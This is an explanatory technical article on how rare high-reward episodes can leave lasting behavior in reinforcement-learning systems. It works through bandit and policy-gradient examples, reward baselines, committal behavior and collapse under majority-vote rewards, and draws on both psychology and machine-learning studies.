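# How rare high-reward episodes leave lasting behavior in reinforcement learning

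## What counts as a lasting effect of a rare reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the learner, by trial and reward. The learner tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Engineers use these methods to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models after their initial training on text. Occasionally an attempt earns far more than the learner usually gets, through luck, a rare success or a flaw in the scoring. Such an attempt is a *rare high-reward episode*, and the question is whether it can leave a habit that persists after the reward is gone.

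A learner chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The left machine pays one coin on about half of all pulls. The right machine pays 100 coins once and never pays again, and the learner keeps playing. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions, sees a reward after each choice, and has to find out which action gives the most reward. *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) explains that the name comes from old slot machines, which people called "one-armed bandits" because they took a player's money at the pull of a lever.

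The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, expressed as probabilities, such as 90% left and 10% right. In the bandit setting that *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) analyzes, the learner stores one number per action, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities. Learning changes the stored numbers. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at a task, such as a single pull in a bandit problem or one complete answer from a language model. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, often with later rewards counting for less.

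How strongly a 100-coin jackpot moves the policy depends on what the algorithm compares it with. The *baseline* is the reward the algorithm subtracts before the update, such as a recent average, and the *advantage* is how much better the sampled action did than the baseline. With a baseline of half a coin, an ordinary one-coin win has an advantage of 0.5 and the jackpot has an advantage of 99.5. Many learners also predict future reward and correct the prediction using the *TD error* (temporal-difference error), which is the reward plus the next prediction, minus the current prediction. A single pull has no next step, so its TD error is just the reward minus the prediction. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) use this form in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, where simulated bandit players update their estimate for the chosen option by a fraction of the TD error after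 each choice.

In *on-policy learning*, the learner trains only on attempts sampled from its current policy, so if it stops pulling a lever, it also stops collecting evidence about that lever. *Replay* means training again on stored past experience, so one jackpot can contribute to many updates.

### The twin-run test

Suppose that some time after the jackpot the learner pulls the right-hand lever on 30% of its turns. To tell whether the jackpot is responsible, we have to compare that figure with what the same learner would have done without the jackpot, because learners that start out identical can come to behave differently through experience. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes feedback loops that give early interactions too much weight.

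*Residue*, in the sense used from here on, is behavior that stays more frequent than it would have been without certain rewarded episodes, after the reward for it has stopped. The definition suggests a test. Copy the learner just before the jackpot. Give one copy the 100 coins and the other copy an ordinary result. Then stop the reward on that lever for both copies, let both go on acting and learning, and record how often each one pulls it. If *p*₁(*t*) is the frequency in the rewarded copy *t* updates after the reward stops, and *p*₀(*t*) is the frequency in the control copy, the residue is

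*D*(*t*) = *p*₁(*t*) − *p*₀(*t*),

averaged over many such pairs, since chance alone will separate any two runs. The half-life is the number of updates that *D* takes to fall to half of *D*(0). If the copies pull the lever on 30% and 10% of turns when the reward stops, and on 16% and 6% of turns 500 updates later, the gap has gone from 20 points to 10 and the half-life is 500 updates. Six of the 16 points left in the rewarded copy have nothing to do with the jackpot.

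Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, put a version of this comparison into mathematics. Two runs share their random numbers and are identical until round *s*, when one of them receives an extra reward of size δ. The learner is a small attention network whose weights stay fixed. Its policy changes only because the record of past actions and rewards in its input grows. With a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, the expected gap between the two policies after *t* rounds is at most a constant times

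(1/*s*) · (*t*/*s*)^(*b*−1) · |δ|,

where *b* depends on the learning rate, the task and the noise. If *b* is below 1, the gap goes to zero. The shrinking learning rate turns the running total of rewards into something like an average, so the share of any one reward falls as the record gets longer. In a simulation of 256 tasks with five actions each, Yu and colleagues added one reward of 1.0 in round 2 of 10 and saw a brief bump in the gap and then a steady decline.

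A curve of this shape has no fixed half-life. For the values of *b* in that simulation, 0.12 to 0.21, the bound halves each time *t* grows by a factor of roughly 2.2 to 2.4, so each halving takes longer than the one before. Some learners may settle at a gap that never halves, so the whole curve is worth reporting alongside the half-life. The ordinary rewards in this set-up continue throughout, so the theorem covers how one shock fades but not what happens when reward stops.

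*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) gives reasons to do the second run rather than delete the jackpot from the record of the first and compute what the learner would have chosen next. Editing a fixed record doesn't capture what happens in an agent that keeps acting, because different rewards would have led to different choices, and those choices to further rewards. The measured effect also depends on what replaces the original rewards. For choice data with a known generating rule, substituting another participant's rewards had an effect of 2.060, while setting every reward to 50 had an effect of 1.043. An experimenter therefore has to specify what the control copy receives in place of the jackpot.

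The closest thing to a twin run in a language model is an experiment in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026). In each pair, two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, started from identical weights and played a two-turn game with the answers A and B. One copy usually received a reward when it answered B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both sampled their own answers, and the baseline for each episode was the mean score of the other seven in its batch. Afterwards Schulz cleared the prompt and reset the optimizer, the routine that turns each batch into a weight change and keeps running averages of past updates. A twin run for a rare reward needs the same reset, or at least a record of whether the experimenter did it, because a very large update can remain in those averages and keep changing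 the weights after the reward has ended.

Schulz then trained both copies on a new task instead of withdrawing the reward, so the experiment does not measure residue. It does show that *D*(*t*) can miss a lasting effect of training. On two of the four answer sequences in the new task, the copies whose rewards had followed their answers began 2.36 and 0.88 percentage points behind their twins, but four updates later they were 9.66 and 12.21 points ahead. Their earlier training had changed how fast they learned, which could not be seen from their answers at the start of the new task. A frequency gap of zero rules out residue as defined here, but some other lasting difference may remain in the weights.

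### Jackpots, magnified successes and repetition

People often use "a reward that stuck" to describe events that work in different ways. A slot machine payout of 100 coins is a *jackpot*, a rare event with a very large reward. If the algorithm uses rewards without rescaling or clipping them, the large reward produces a large update.

A *magnified success* is a rare event with an ordinary reward that the algorithm itself scales up. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes an example in GiGPO, a method for training language-model agents that compares attempts passing through the same situation. Suppose eight attempts pass through one situation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Seven take a good action, and three of those succeed. One takes a worse action and succeeds by luck. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The method subtracts the average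 and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the worse action an advantage of +1, while the seven attempts with the good action average about −0.14. The update therefore favors the worse action because of one lucky sample, although its reward was the same as any other success. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, raises a similar issue.

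With *repetition*, no single reward stands out. The game in Schulz's experiment gave a reward of 1 nine times in ten when a copy produced the correct two-answer sequence. Across eight pairs of copies, those whose rewards followed their answers produced the sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, while their twins, whose rewards did not, produced it in 634. All the copies had already learned the sequence at the start, so frequent reward maintained the behavior in the first group while it declined in the second.

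The distinction matters for identifying the cause of a lasting behavior and choosing a remedy. A cap on rewards would shrink the jackpot but leave the magnified success unchanged, because a reward of 1 is already small. The cases can also occur in sequence. A lucky success makes a behavior somewhat more likely, so the learner tries it more often, and if the behavior is still rewarded, repetition strengthens it further. By then the habit is partly due to one rare event, but much more to the hundreds of ordinary rewards that followed. A twin run can separate these contributions only if the reward stops soon after the rare event.

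Some of what looks like an effect of reward may come from practicing the behavior that the reward encouraged. Schulz trained additional copies to imitate the rewarded copies' answers, without the episode-by-episode rewards. On the new task, these imitators gained 3.35 points over copies with no reward learning, nearly as much as the rewarded copies' 3.81, though this result concerns later learning speed rather than a persisting habit. Hoxha and colleagues point to a similar ambiguity in human choices. People repeat past choices more than the outcomes justify. Either good news moves their estimates more than bad news does, or choosing an option makes them more likely to choose it again regardless of the outcome, and *D*(*t*) combines these effects.

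### Acquisition, spread and persistence

*Acquisition* is when a behavior becomes more common while it still earns reward. *Spread* is when the behavior appears in contexts where it never earned reward. For example, a learner may start pulling the right-hand lever on every machine in the room, or a language model may carry a trick from one kind of prompt to another. *Persistence*, the only one of the three that counts as residue, is what remains of the behavior after the reward ends.

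Evidence of acquisition, persistence or spread is weak evidence of the other two. A behavior can take over during training and vanish within a few updates once it is no longer rewarded. It can also persist on the original task without spreading to others. Studies of language models often measure acquisition and sometimes spread, but they seldom withdraw the reward to test persistence. Some test a frozen model after training. Without further updates, the model cannot unlearn the behavior, so the behavior will look persistent even if more training would have easily removed it.

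### Two precedents from psychology

Psychologists have studied the withdrawal of rewards in animals and people for most of a century, and one of their findings seems to bear directly on rare rewards. Once rewards stop, behavior that was rewarded only some of the time tends to last longer than behavior that was rewarded every time. This is called the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*, where *extinction* means the decline of a learned behavior after its reward ends. *Avian Emotions* describes the effect as ubiquitous across many species.

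James, O'Malley and Tunney (2016), in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, measured how long people kept gambling on a simulated slot machine after it stopped paying. The 122 participants could gamble or skip on each trial. The machine paid on 70% of trials for some players and 30% for others, with the same average prize. Once a player had won more than £10, the machine paid nothing for 50 trials. Players used to the lower rate kept gambling for longer. With long pauses between trials, the paper's fitted model implies about 26 further gambles for a typical player in the low-rate group and about 6 in the high-rate group. The low-rate players would also have needed many more trials to reach £10, so they had more practice as well as less frequent rewards.

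This is persistence after withdrawal, but the experiment varied how often people won, so it provides little evidence about the effect of one exceptional win. Studies of win size have had conflicting results. *Impact of Jackpot And Near-Miss Magnitude On Rate And Subjective Probability* (Dillen and Dixon, 2008) describes a 2004 experiment by Weatherly, Sauter and King in which players who had one large early win quit sooner than players who had won the same total in small, frequent amounts. It also cites a 2003 study by Delfabbro and Thrupp that links large early wins to later gambling problems, though the correlation cannot show which came first. James and colleagues mention another experiment, by Kassinove and Schare, in which big wins made no difference to persistence.

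Reward learning does not always make behavior last longer when rewards were intermittent. Lowe, Almér and colleagues (2017) note in *Affective–associative two-process theory* that in some experiments where the same subject experiences both reward rates, the reliably rewarded behavior lasts longer. One explanation of the usual result is that a subject used to intermittent rewards is also used to stretches without them, so it is slow to detect that rewards have stopped. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* cites a simulated agent, built by Redish and colleagues, that shows the effect because it uses the time since its last reward to tell situations apart. There is no obvious reason to expect the effect in an artificial learner without some such mechanism.

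The other precedent, Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein (2013), is about the effect of a single outcome. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* analyzed more than 200,000 choices by 200 students. In each block of 100 trials, a student chose between two unmarked buttons. The safe button paid a fixed sum, and the risky one paid a high or a low sum with about the same average. Students went on to choose the risky button 47% of the time when their first risky press paid the high sum, and 31% of the time when it paid the low sum. A gap remained on the hundredth trial. Shteingart and colleagues call this effect *outcome primacy*.

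Chance determined the outcome of the first risky press, so the comparison is close to a twin run, with many people in place of identical copies. In about a third of the problems, the risky button rarely paid the high sum. The influence of the first outcome did not differ detectably between these problems and those where high payoffs were common. But the rewards never stopped, so the 16-point gap shows persistence under continuing reward, not resistance to extinction. The design also isolates the effect of the *first* outcome, whereas a jackpot in training may come after thousands of ordinary episodes.

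Lucky wins should arguably wear off faster than unlucky losses, because a person who overrates an option tries it again and is corrected, while a person who underrates it avoids it and never discovers the error. An artificial learner that keeps sampling and updating should benefit from the same correction. To see what a standard artificial learner would do, Shteingart and colleagues fitted a Q-learning model to each student's choices. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and corrects it using the prediction error. The simulated students chose the risky button 40% of the time after either first outcome, and the gap between the two groups was statistically undetectable from trial 13 onward. The lasting gap appeared only after they changed the update rule so that the first outcome completely replaced the starting estimate. The simulated figures were then 47% and 32%, close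 to the human ones.

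## Theory: one lucky reward in a policy-gradient learner

Policy-gradient methods change a policy directly. They make an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. With only two actions, the arithmetic is simple enough to trace the effect of a single large, lucky reward from when it arrives until the effect fades.

### The update for two actions

With stored numbers θ₁ and θ₂ for the two arms, the softmax function gives arm 2 the probability

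*p* = e^θ₂ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂).

After each pull, the learner changes θ₁ and θ₂ by the learning rate α times the advantage *A* times the slope of the logarithm of the chosen arm's probability with respect to each. A positive *A* therefore makes the chosen arm more likely. When the learner pulls arm 2, the slope is 1 − *p* for θ₂ and −(1 − *p*) for θ₁, so θ₂ rises by α*A*(1 − *p*) and θ₁ falls by the same amount. When it pulls arm 1, θ₁ rises by α*Ap* and θ₂ falls by the same amount.

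Only the difference *z* = θ₂ − θ₁ matters to the policy. It equals the log-odds of arm 2, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and it changes by

+2α*A*(1 − *p*) after a pull of arm 2, and −2α*Ap* after a pull of arm 1.

Suppose the arms pay μ₁ and μ₂ on average and the baseline is *b*. Weighting the two changes by how often each pull happens gives an average change of

2α*p*(1 − *p*)(μ₂ − μ₁).

The baseline cancels out of the average update, so it affects only how individual updates vary around that average. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when *p* is close to 0 or 1, so a policy that has nearly settled on one arm changes slowly.

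### A jackpot and its aftermath

*Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (Osband, 2026) describes a slot machine on which this update can go wrong. Arm 1 always pays $1. Arm 2 pays $50 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 50 cents a pull. Suppose a learner facing these payoffs pulls arm 2 on 5% of its turns, with a learning rate of 0.05 and a baseline that stays at 1.

When the probability of choosing arm 2 is 5%, its log-odds are ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. A jackpot has an advantage of 50 − 1 = 49, so a single jackpot adds 2 × 0.05 × 49 × 0.95 = 4.66 to the log-odds. The new log-odds are 1.71, so the learner now chooses arm 2, the worse arm, with probability 84.7%.

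The probability of pulling arm 2 falls back more slowly than it rose. A pull of arm 1 has an advantage of zero and changes nothing. A losing pull of arm 2 has an advantage of −1 and lowers the log-odds by 0.1(1 − *p*), which is only 0.015 at first. Since the learner makes such a pull with probability *p*, the average change per step without another jackpot is −0.1*p*(1 − *p*) in log-odds, or −0.1*p*²(1 − *p*)² in probability. Returning to 5% therefore takes 336 steps, which is ten times the integral of 1/(*p*²(1 − *p*)²) from 0.05 to 0.847. Weighting each step by *p* gives about 101 pulls of arm 2 during the return. The chance that the learner hits another jackpot before it has recovered from the first is therefore 1 − 0.99¹⁰¹, or 64%.

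If arm 2 gives no reward after the jackpot, the same equations give the twin-run comparison with a control copy that received no reward when it pulled arm 2.

| Steps after the jackpot | Arm 2, copy with jackpot | Arm 2, control copy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.7% | 4.6% | 80.1 |
| 100 | 42.4% | 3.2% | 39.2 |
| 200 | 12.0% | 2.5% | 9.5 |
| 336 | 5.0% | 1.9% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4 |

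The gap halves in about 100 steps and again after roughly 45 more, and each later halving takes longer than the one before. This residue is still present when the copy that got the lucky reward returns to 5%, because the control copy has reached 1.9% by then.

The learning rate can change which arm the average update in probability favors. On the original machine, the average change in log-odds favors the better arm, but when the probability of choosing arm 2, the worse arm, starts at 5%, the average change in *probability* favors arm 2. Each pull of arm 2 has a 1% chance of raising that probability by 79.7 percentage points and a 99% chance of lowering it by 0.43, for an average gain of 0.37 points. With a learning rate one-tenth as large, the average change is a loss.

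### Committal behavior

Because the baseline cancels from the average update, researchers long treated it mainly as a way to reduce noise. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested whether it has other effects. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimizing value produce the same variance. They tested such a pair on learners choosing among three arms that gave fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The learners began with about 88% of their probability on the worst arm and less than 1% on the best.

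With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best arm, though some did so slowly. With the lower one, the policies quickly became almost deterministic, and some settled on the arm that paid 0.7. When the baseline is low, nearly every reward exceeds it, so whichever arm the learner pulls becomes more likely. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behavior. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the learner shifts probability from the arm it pulled to the others.

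In the slot machine example, a baseline of −1 gives a losing pull of arm 2 an advantage of +1, so the update strengthens that arm. The average update is the same as before, because pulls of arm 1 now have an advantage of 2 and shift the policy more strongly toward arm 1. But a learner that has just hit the jackpot rarely pulls arm 1, so it rarely gets this correction.

Chung and colleagues prove that lock-in can be permanent for *natural policy gradient*, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, which makes updates to rare actions very large. On the slot machine, the jackpot would add 49 to the log-odds instead of 4.66, and the learner would need about 920 losing pulls to get back to 5%. Lock-in can also happen without a jackpot. With two arms that give fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of simulated runs settled on the arm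 with reward 0. A few early pulls of that arm were enough to cause this, and larger step sizes made it more common. For ordinary policy gradient on the same problem, they prove that the policy eventually converges to the better arm, but in simulation a negative baseline could still keep it near the worse one.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) quantifies this tendency with the *committal rate*. If the learner happens to sample action *a* at every step, the probability it leaves for all other actions, 1 − π*ₜ*(*a*), may shrink. The committal rate is the largest exponent *k* (strictly, the supremum) for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/*t*^*k*.

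The critical committal rate is 1. The chance that the learner never tries another action is the product of π*ₜ*(*a*) over all future steps. If the remaining probability, 1 − π*ₜ*(*a*), is 1/*t*² from step 2 onward, that product is one half, so the learner has an even chance of staying with *a* forever. If it is 1/*t*, the product is zero, and the learner eventually samples another action. The learner is therefore certain to converge to the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is at most 1.

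A common baseline, the average reward the current policy earns, puts the learner exactly at this boundary. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) compares natural policy gradient with and without this *value baseline*, for positive rewards. Without it, each repeated pull adds a similar amount to the log-odds, so the probability left for other actions shrinks exponentially and the committal rate is infinite. With it, the baseline approaches the reward of the favored action as the policy concentrates there. The advantage therefore shrinks toward zero, the log-odds grow only logarithmically, and the committal rate is 1. The paper proves that the learner with the baseline converges to the best action with probability 1. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, which instead controls how aggressively the learner updates on its own samples.

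The committal-rate calculation assumes that each action always gives the same reward. For noisy rewards, the convergence proof requires the true average reward as the baseline and a learning rate that depends on the action's true advantage, neither of which a real learner knows. Convergence can also be very slow. In one simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the runner-up 0.95. A learner that started with an 88% probability of choosing the runner-up kept favoring it for about eight million updates before moving away from it.

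### Rewarding surprise, and the gambling failure

Natural policy gradient enlarges the update for any rare action, good or bad. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, proposes a rule that treats the two cases differently. It starts from *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action. An action at 5% has a surprisal of 3.0, and one at 85% has a surprisal of 0.16. Advantage times surprisal gives what Osband calls *delight*, and the rule multiplies each ordinary update by

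*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−delight/η)),

where the temperature η is 1 in Osband's experiments. A rare success gets a weight near 1, a rare failure a weight near 0, and a familiar action about one half. The reasoning is that the policy already avoids an unlikely action that failed, so pushing it down further achieves little, while an unlikely success is worth repeating.

This helps when rewards are reliable. Osband trained a small network to classify handwritten digits, telling it only whether each guess was right, and the rule closed about half the gap between ordinary policy gradient and training on the correct labels. It also outperformed standard methods at teaching a small transformer to reverse sequences, and it matched or beat them across 28 simulated control environments. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) started learners with a 94% chance of choosing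 the worst of three arms and a 1% chance of choosing the best. Ordinary policy gradient needed more than 7,000 updates to escape, and the new rule was much faster. They explain the difference by noting that bad arms lower the average reward, which makes a mediocre favorite look good. Shrinking the updates from rare failures removes most of that effect.

The slot machine example shows this asymmetry. When arm 2 has a 5% chance of being chosen, the jackpot has a delight of 49 × 3.0 = 147 and receives full weight. A losing pull has a delight of −3.0 and a weight of 0.048, so the correction is about 21 times weaker than under ordinary policy gradient. If arm 2 stops paying after one jackpot, its probability takes about 437 losing pulls and 2,900 steps to fall from 84.7% back to 5%, compared with 101 pulls and 336 steps under ordinary policy gradient.

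If the jackpots continue and the baseline is fixed at 1, the average update favors the worse arm until the learner chooses that arm about 93% of the time. Large steps do not cause this, because the learning rate multiplies every term equally. Replacing the fixed baseline with the policy's true average reward lowers that figure to about 70%. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) notes that the rule is deliberately biased and that the baseline can change the direction of its average update.

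Osband describes this failure as a gambling problem and tests it on the digit task by adding random noise to the reward whenever the network guesses "0". The rule beat ordinary policy gradient while the noise had a standard deviation below 1. Near 1, the rule's performance collapsed, while ordinary policy gradient declined gradually. The two methods declined together when every guess had equally noisy rewards, so the failure comes from one action being much noisier than the rest. The proof uses bell-shaped noise, so a bad but very noisy action beats the baseline on nearly half its tries. The slot machine beats it once in a hundred pulls, by a huge margin, which is closer to what people mean by a jackpot.

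A better formula for weighting single samples would not solve the problem. Suppose a second machine has an arm that pays $50 on every pull, and the learner has just tried it for the first time. On both machines, the learner receives a reward of 50 from an action with probability 0.05. Any rule that uses only those two numbers must treat both cases the same, although the learner should keep pulling the arm only on the second machine. Osband concludes that telling a breakthrough from a lucky draw requires repeated trials or a learned model of the reward. Reward clipping has the same limit because it shrinks both payouts equally.

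### Why luck should correct itself

A lucky win tends to make the learner repeat the winning action. In the slot-machine example, the learner makes 62 losing pulls of arm 2 in the first 88 steps after the jackpot, and these lower its probability of choosing that arm from 85% to 50%. Bad luck is slower to correct because the learner avoids the arm it would need to retry. The organization theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the *hot-stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

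The two-action update has the same asymmetry. Its average size is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a good action whose probability has fallen to 0.1% recovers about 50 times more slowly at first than one at 5%. By this argument, chance should more often cause lasting damage by making the learner abandon a good action than by making it keep a bad one.

Convergence theorems rule out a permanent effect from one jackpot in some policy-gradient models. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that a softmax learner reaches the best arm with a sufficiently small constant learning rate and no special noise control. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the result to constant learning rates of any size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it again, to policies that compute their scores from shared features of the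 arms, under conditions on those features. If both copies in a twin run eventually settle on the same arm, the gap between them must go to zero. However, the theorems give no useful bound on how long this takes, so the effect may still last through a finite training run.

Self-correction depends on the extra tries earning less than expected, and on the learner updating on those lower rewards. If a high reward came from a flaw in the scoring, repeating the behavior may earn it again. In that case, the behavior was rare only because the learner seldom found it, and the extra tries strengthen it. A learner that was simply lucky can also get lucky again, as with the 64% chance of a second jackpot.

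The learner may also discard disappointing results. Osband's *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* studies a version of the delight rule that saves computation by skipping most updates, and in one setting it skips every sample with a negative advantage. On the digit task, keeping only the 3% of samples with the most delight barely reduced accuracy. On the slot machine with its baseline at 1, skipping every negative advantage would discard all the losing pulls but keep the jackpot, so arm 2 would stay at 84.7% or rise further. Osband lists losing this negative evidence as one of the method's limitations.

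### When the policy sets its own reward

Self-correction also requires that the reward not depend on the policy's current action probabilities. This isn't true in *test-time reinforcement learning*, where a language model is trained on questions without known answers. The model answers each question several times, and the answers that match the majority are rewarded. The most common answer is therefore reinforced whether or not it is correct, and the model tends to end up giving only that answer.

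In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyze how much exploration keeps a policy from collapsing. Exploration here means any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. They find two thresholds. Below the lower one, only collapsed policies are stable, and above the upper one, only spread-out policies are. Between the two, both are stable, and the outcome depends on where the policy starts. Because of this dependence on history, called *hysteresis*, an amount of exploration that would have prevented a collapse may be too small to undo it.

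The thresholds for exploration strength have exact formulas when the reward is the probability that another sample agrees and exploration pulls the policy toward giving all *n* answers equal probability. They are 1/*n* and *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), or 0.10 and 0.28 with ten answers. At an exploration strength of 0.20, a policy with one leading answer and nine equal others returns to an even spread if the leader starts below about 23.5%. If the leader starts above that, it climbs to about 76.5% and stays there. One lucky reward that lifts the leader from 20% to 30% would therefore make its lead permanent, though this is not residue in the strict sense because the agreement reward continues throughout.

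The choice of optimizer can affect whether hysteresis appears. In one test, Hwang and Hwang added exploration by leaking probability between neighboring actions after each learning step. With plain gradient steps, preventing collapse took a leak of 0.024, while undoing it took 0.038. With Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients, the two values were 0.01378 and 0.01381, and the hysteresis was gone. But the leak bypasses the optimizer. When they put exploration into the training objective, so that it passed through the optimizer along with the reward, the hysteresis remained under AdamW, a close relative of Adam.

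It also appeared when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, was trained with AdamW to answer 64 multiple-choice questions with single letters. With 64 samples per question, a bonus for rare answers at a strength of 0.974 kept a model from collapsing if its answers were spread out at the start. The same bonus left an already collapsed model collapsed for all 900 training steps, while a bonus of 2.433 ended the collapse within 40 steps. On a typical question, the collapsed model gave all letters other than its preferred one a combined probability of about two in a hundred million, so on most questions it never sampled an alternative that the bonus could reward.

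### What the idealized models leave out

Most of these calculations cover a single decision, with a separate number stored for each action. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so an update from one prompt can change its behavior on others. The 64 questions in the letter experiment shared one set of trainable weights, and Hwang and Hwang found that the answers to most of them collapsed onto the same letter. If each question had its own entry in a table, an update on one question could not affect the others.

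Sharing weights can also break the delight rule's guarantee of finding the best policy. Mei and Osband prove this guarantee for a learner that has separate parameters for each situation and knows the exact advantages, but they also construct a case with shared parameters in which the rule can converge to a worse policy. In their digit experiments with a shared network, the rule still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary policy gradient, so this failure isn't typical.

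The slot-machine learner also updates after every pull, whereas large training runs average many samples into one update. If the jackpot were one of 100 pulls in a batch, it would raise the probability of choosing arm 2 from 5% to only about 5.2%. The fixed baseline is another simplification. A baseline that tracked the running average of recent rewards would jump after a $50 payout. For a while, the reliable $1 from arm 1 could then fall below the baseline, and each pull of arm 1 would make the learner less likely to choose that arm again.

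## High-variance returns and reward clipping

Arm 2 of the slot machine averages 50 cents a pull, but its payouts have a standard deviation of about $5, ten times the average. A run of 100 pulls has a 37% chance of no jackpot, which makes the arm look worthless, and a 26% chance of two or more, which makes it look at least as good as the reliable $1. The standard error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of pulls, so the learner needs about 2,500 pulls to reduce it to 10 cents. *Heavy-tailed* rewards are worse, because the probability of a large reward falls so slowly with its size that ever larger values keep turning up, and in extreme cases the variance is infinite.

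One jackpot can also distort a running value estimate. Suppose a learner values arm 2 at 50 cents, moves that estimate a tenth of the way toward each new payout, and always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. A $50 jackpot raises the estimate to $5.45, and the learner then needs 17 losing pulls in a row to bring it below $1.

Neural networks usually learn values by reducing the squared prediction error. In a batch of 100 pulls with one jackpot, a network that correctly predicts 50 cents is off by $49.50 on the jackpot and by 50 cents on each of the other pulls, so the jackpot accounts for 99% of the squared error. Reward size matters even more in the network's lower layers. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the values the network has to predict, while updates to the layers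 below grow with the square of those values.

### Good on average, bad in a typical history

With enough pulls, the learner would discover that arm 2 is worth only 50 cents, but more data doesn't help when the average itself is misleading. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin-toss game. An agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction of its money to bet each round. It gains 50% of its stake on heads and loses 40% on tails, so betting everything increases its expected wealth by 5% a round.

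After two rounds of betting everything, the four equally likely histories end with 225, 90, 90 and 36. The average is 110.25, but only one of the four is ahead. One head and one tail together multiply the agent's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical history loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about 13,150, but an agent with 50 heads and 50 tails has 0.52 left. The chance of finishing ahead is about 14%. More than half of the expected wealth comes from histories with at least 71 heads, which happen about once in 62,000 games.

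Baumann and colleagues call such a process *non-ergodic*, meaning the average over many parallel runs differs from the average over time in one long run. They report that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, also learned policies that lost money in this game, although less quickly than betting everything. Betting a quarter of the money each round would have made the money in a typical run grow by about 0.6% a round.

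Researchers have described three remedies, each of which produced a winning policy. The agent can train on changes in a transformed return, such as the logarithm of its wealth. It can also include the long-run growth rate in its objective, or play many rounds within each training episode so that compounding affects what it learns. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on fairly simple tasks.

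The slot machine differs because its payouts do not compound, so a player who stays with arm 2 for long enough will average 50 cents a pull. The coin toss also never withdraws the reward, so it is relevant to why a learner might adopt a policy that rarely earns a reward, but not to whether the policy would persist.

### A reward peak that distorts a value estimate

In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a large reward makes the worse of two ten-step paths look better. The steady path gives a reward of 2 at every step. The peak path gives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the others. With rewards discounted by 5% per step, the total is about 16.05 for the steady path and 12.81 for the peak path.

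A network with one hidden layer of 16 units learned to predict these values over 1,000 episodes, while a fixed random policy chose the paths. Veselý and colleagues varied λ, which controls the *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recently visited states that lets a TD error correct predictions for earlier states as well as the current one. At λ = 0, the error corrects only the current state's prediction, and at λ = 1, the learner effectively uses the full return.

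Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, the network valued the peak path above the steady one when λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50. This error disappeared under RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes. Veselý and colleagues attribute the error to "gradient shocks", in which the large reward produces an update that changes weights shared by many states. RMSprop would dampen such an update. Veselý and colleagues liken the result to the peak-end rule in psychology, the finding that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end.

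However, the loss they used could favor an early peak for another reason. It was

Σ λ^*t* (*V*(*sₜ*) − [*rₜ* + γ*V*(*sₜ*₊₁)])²,

where *V* is the predicted value, γ is the discount factor and *t* counts steps from the start of the episode. In a standard trace, the power of λ depends on the distance between a state and a later error. Here it depends on how far into the episode the error occurs. At λ = 0.3, an error at the third step counts about 4,600 times as much as one at the tenth.

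Suppose training has fitted only the first three steps, and the network still predicts zero for the rest. The steady path then looks worth 5.7 and the peak path 9.0. With four steps fitted, the steady path looks worth 7.4, which is still less than the peak path, and only with the fifth does it look better. A learner that neglects late steps would therefore prefer the peak path even without a gradient shock. This would also explain why the bias appears at intermediate values of λ. When λ is very small, even the third step barely counts, and when λ is near 1, all ten steps count. RMSprop could remove this bias too, because it makes larger updates to weights that have had small gradients.

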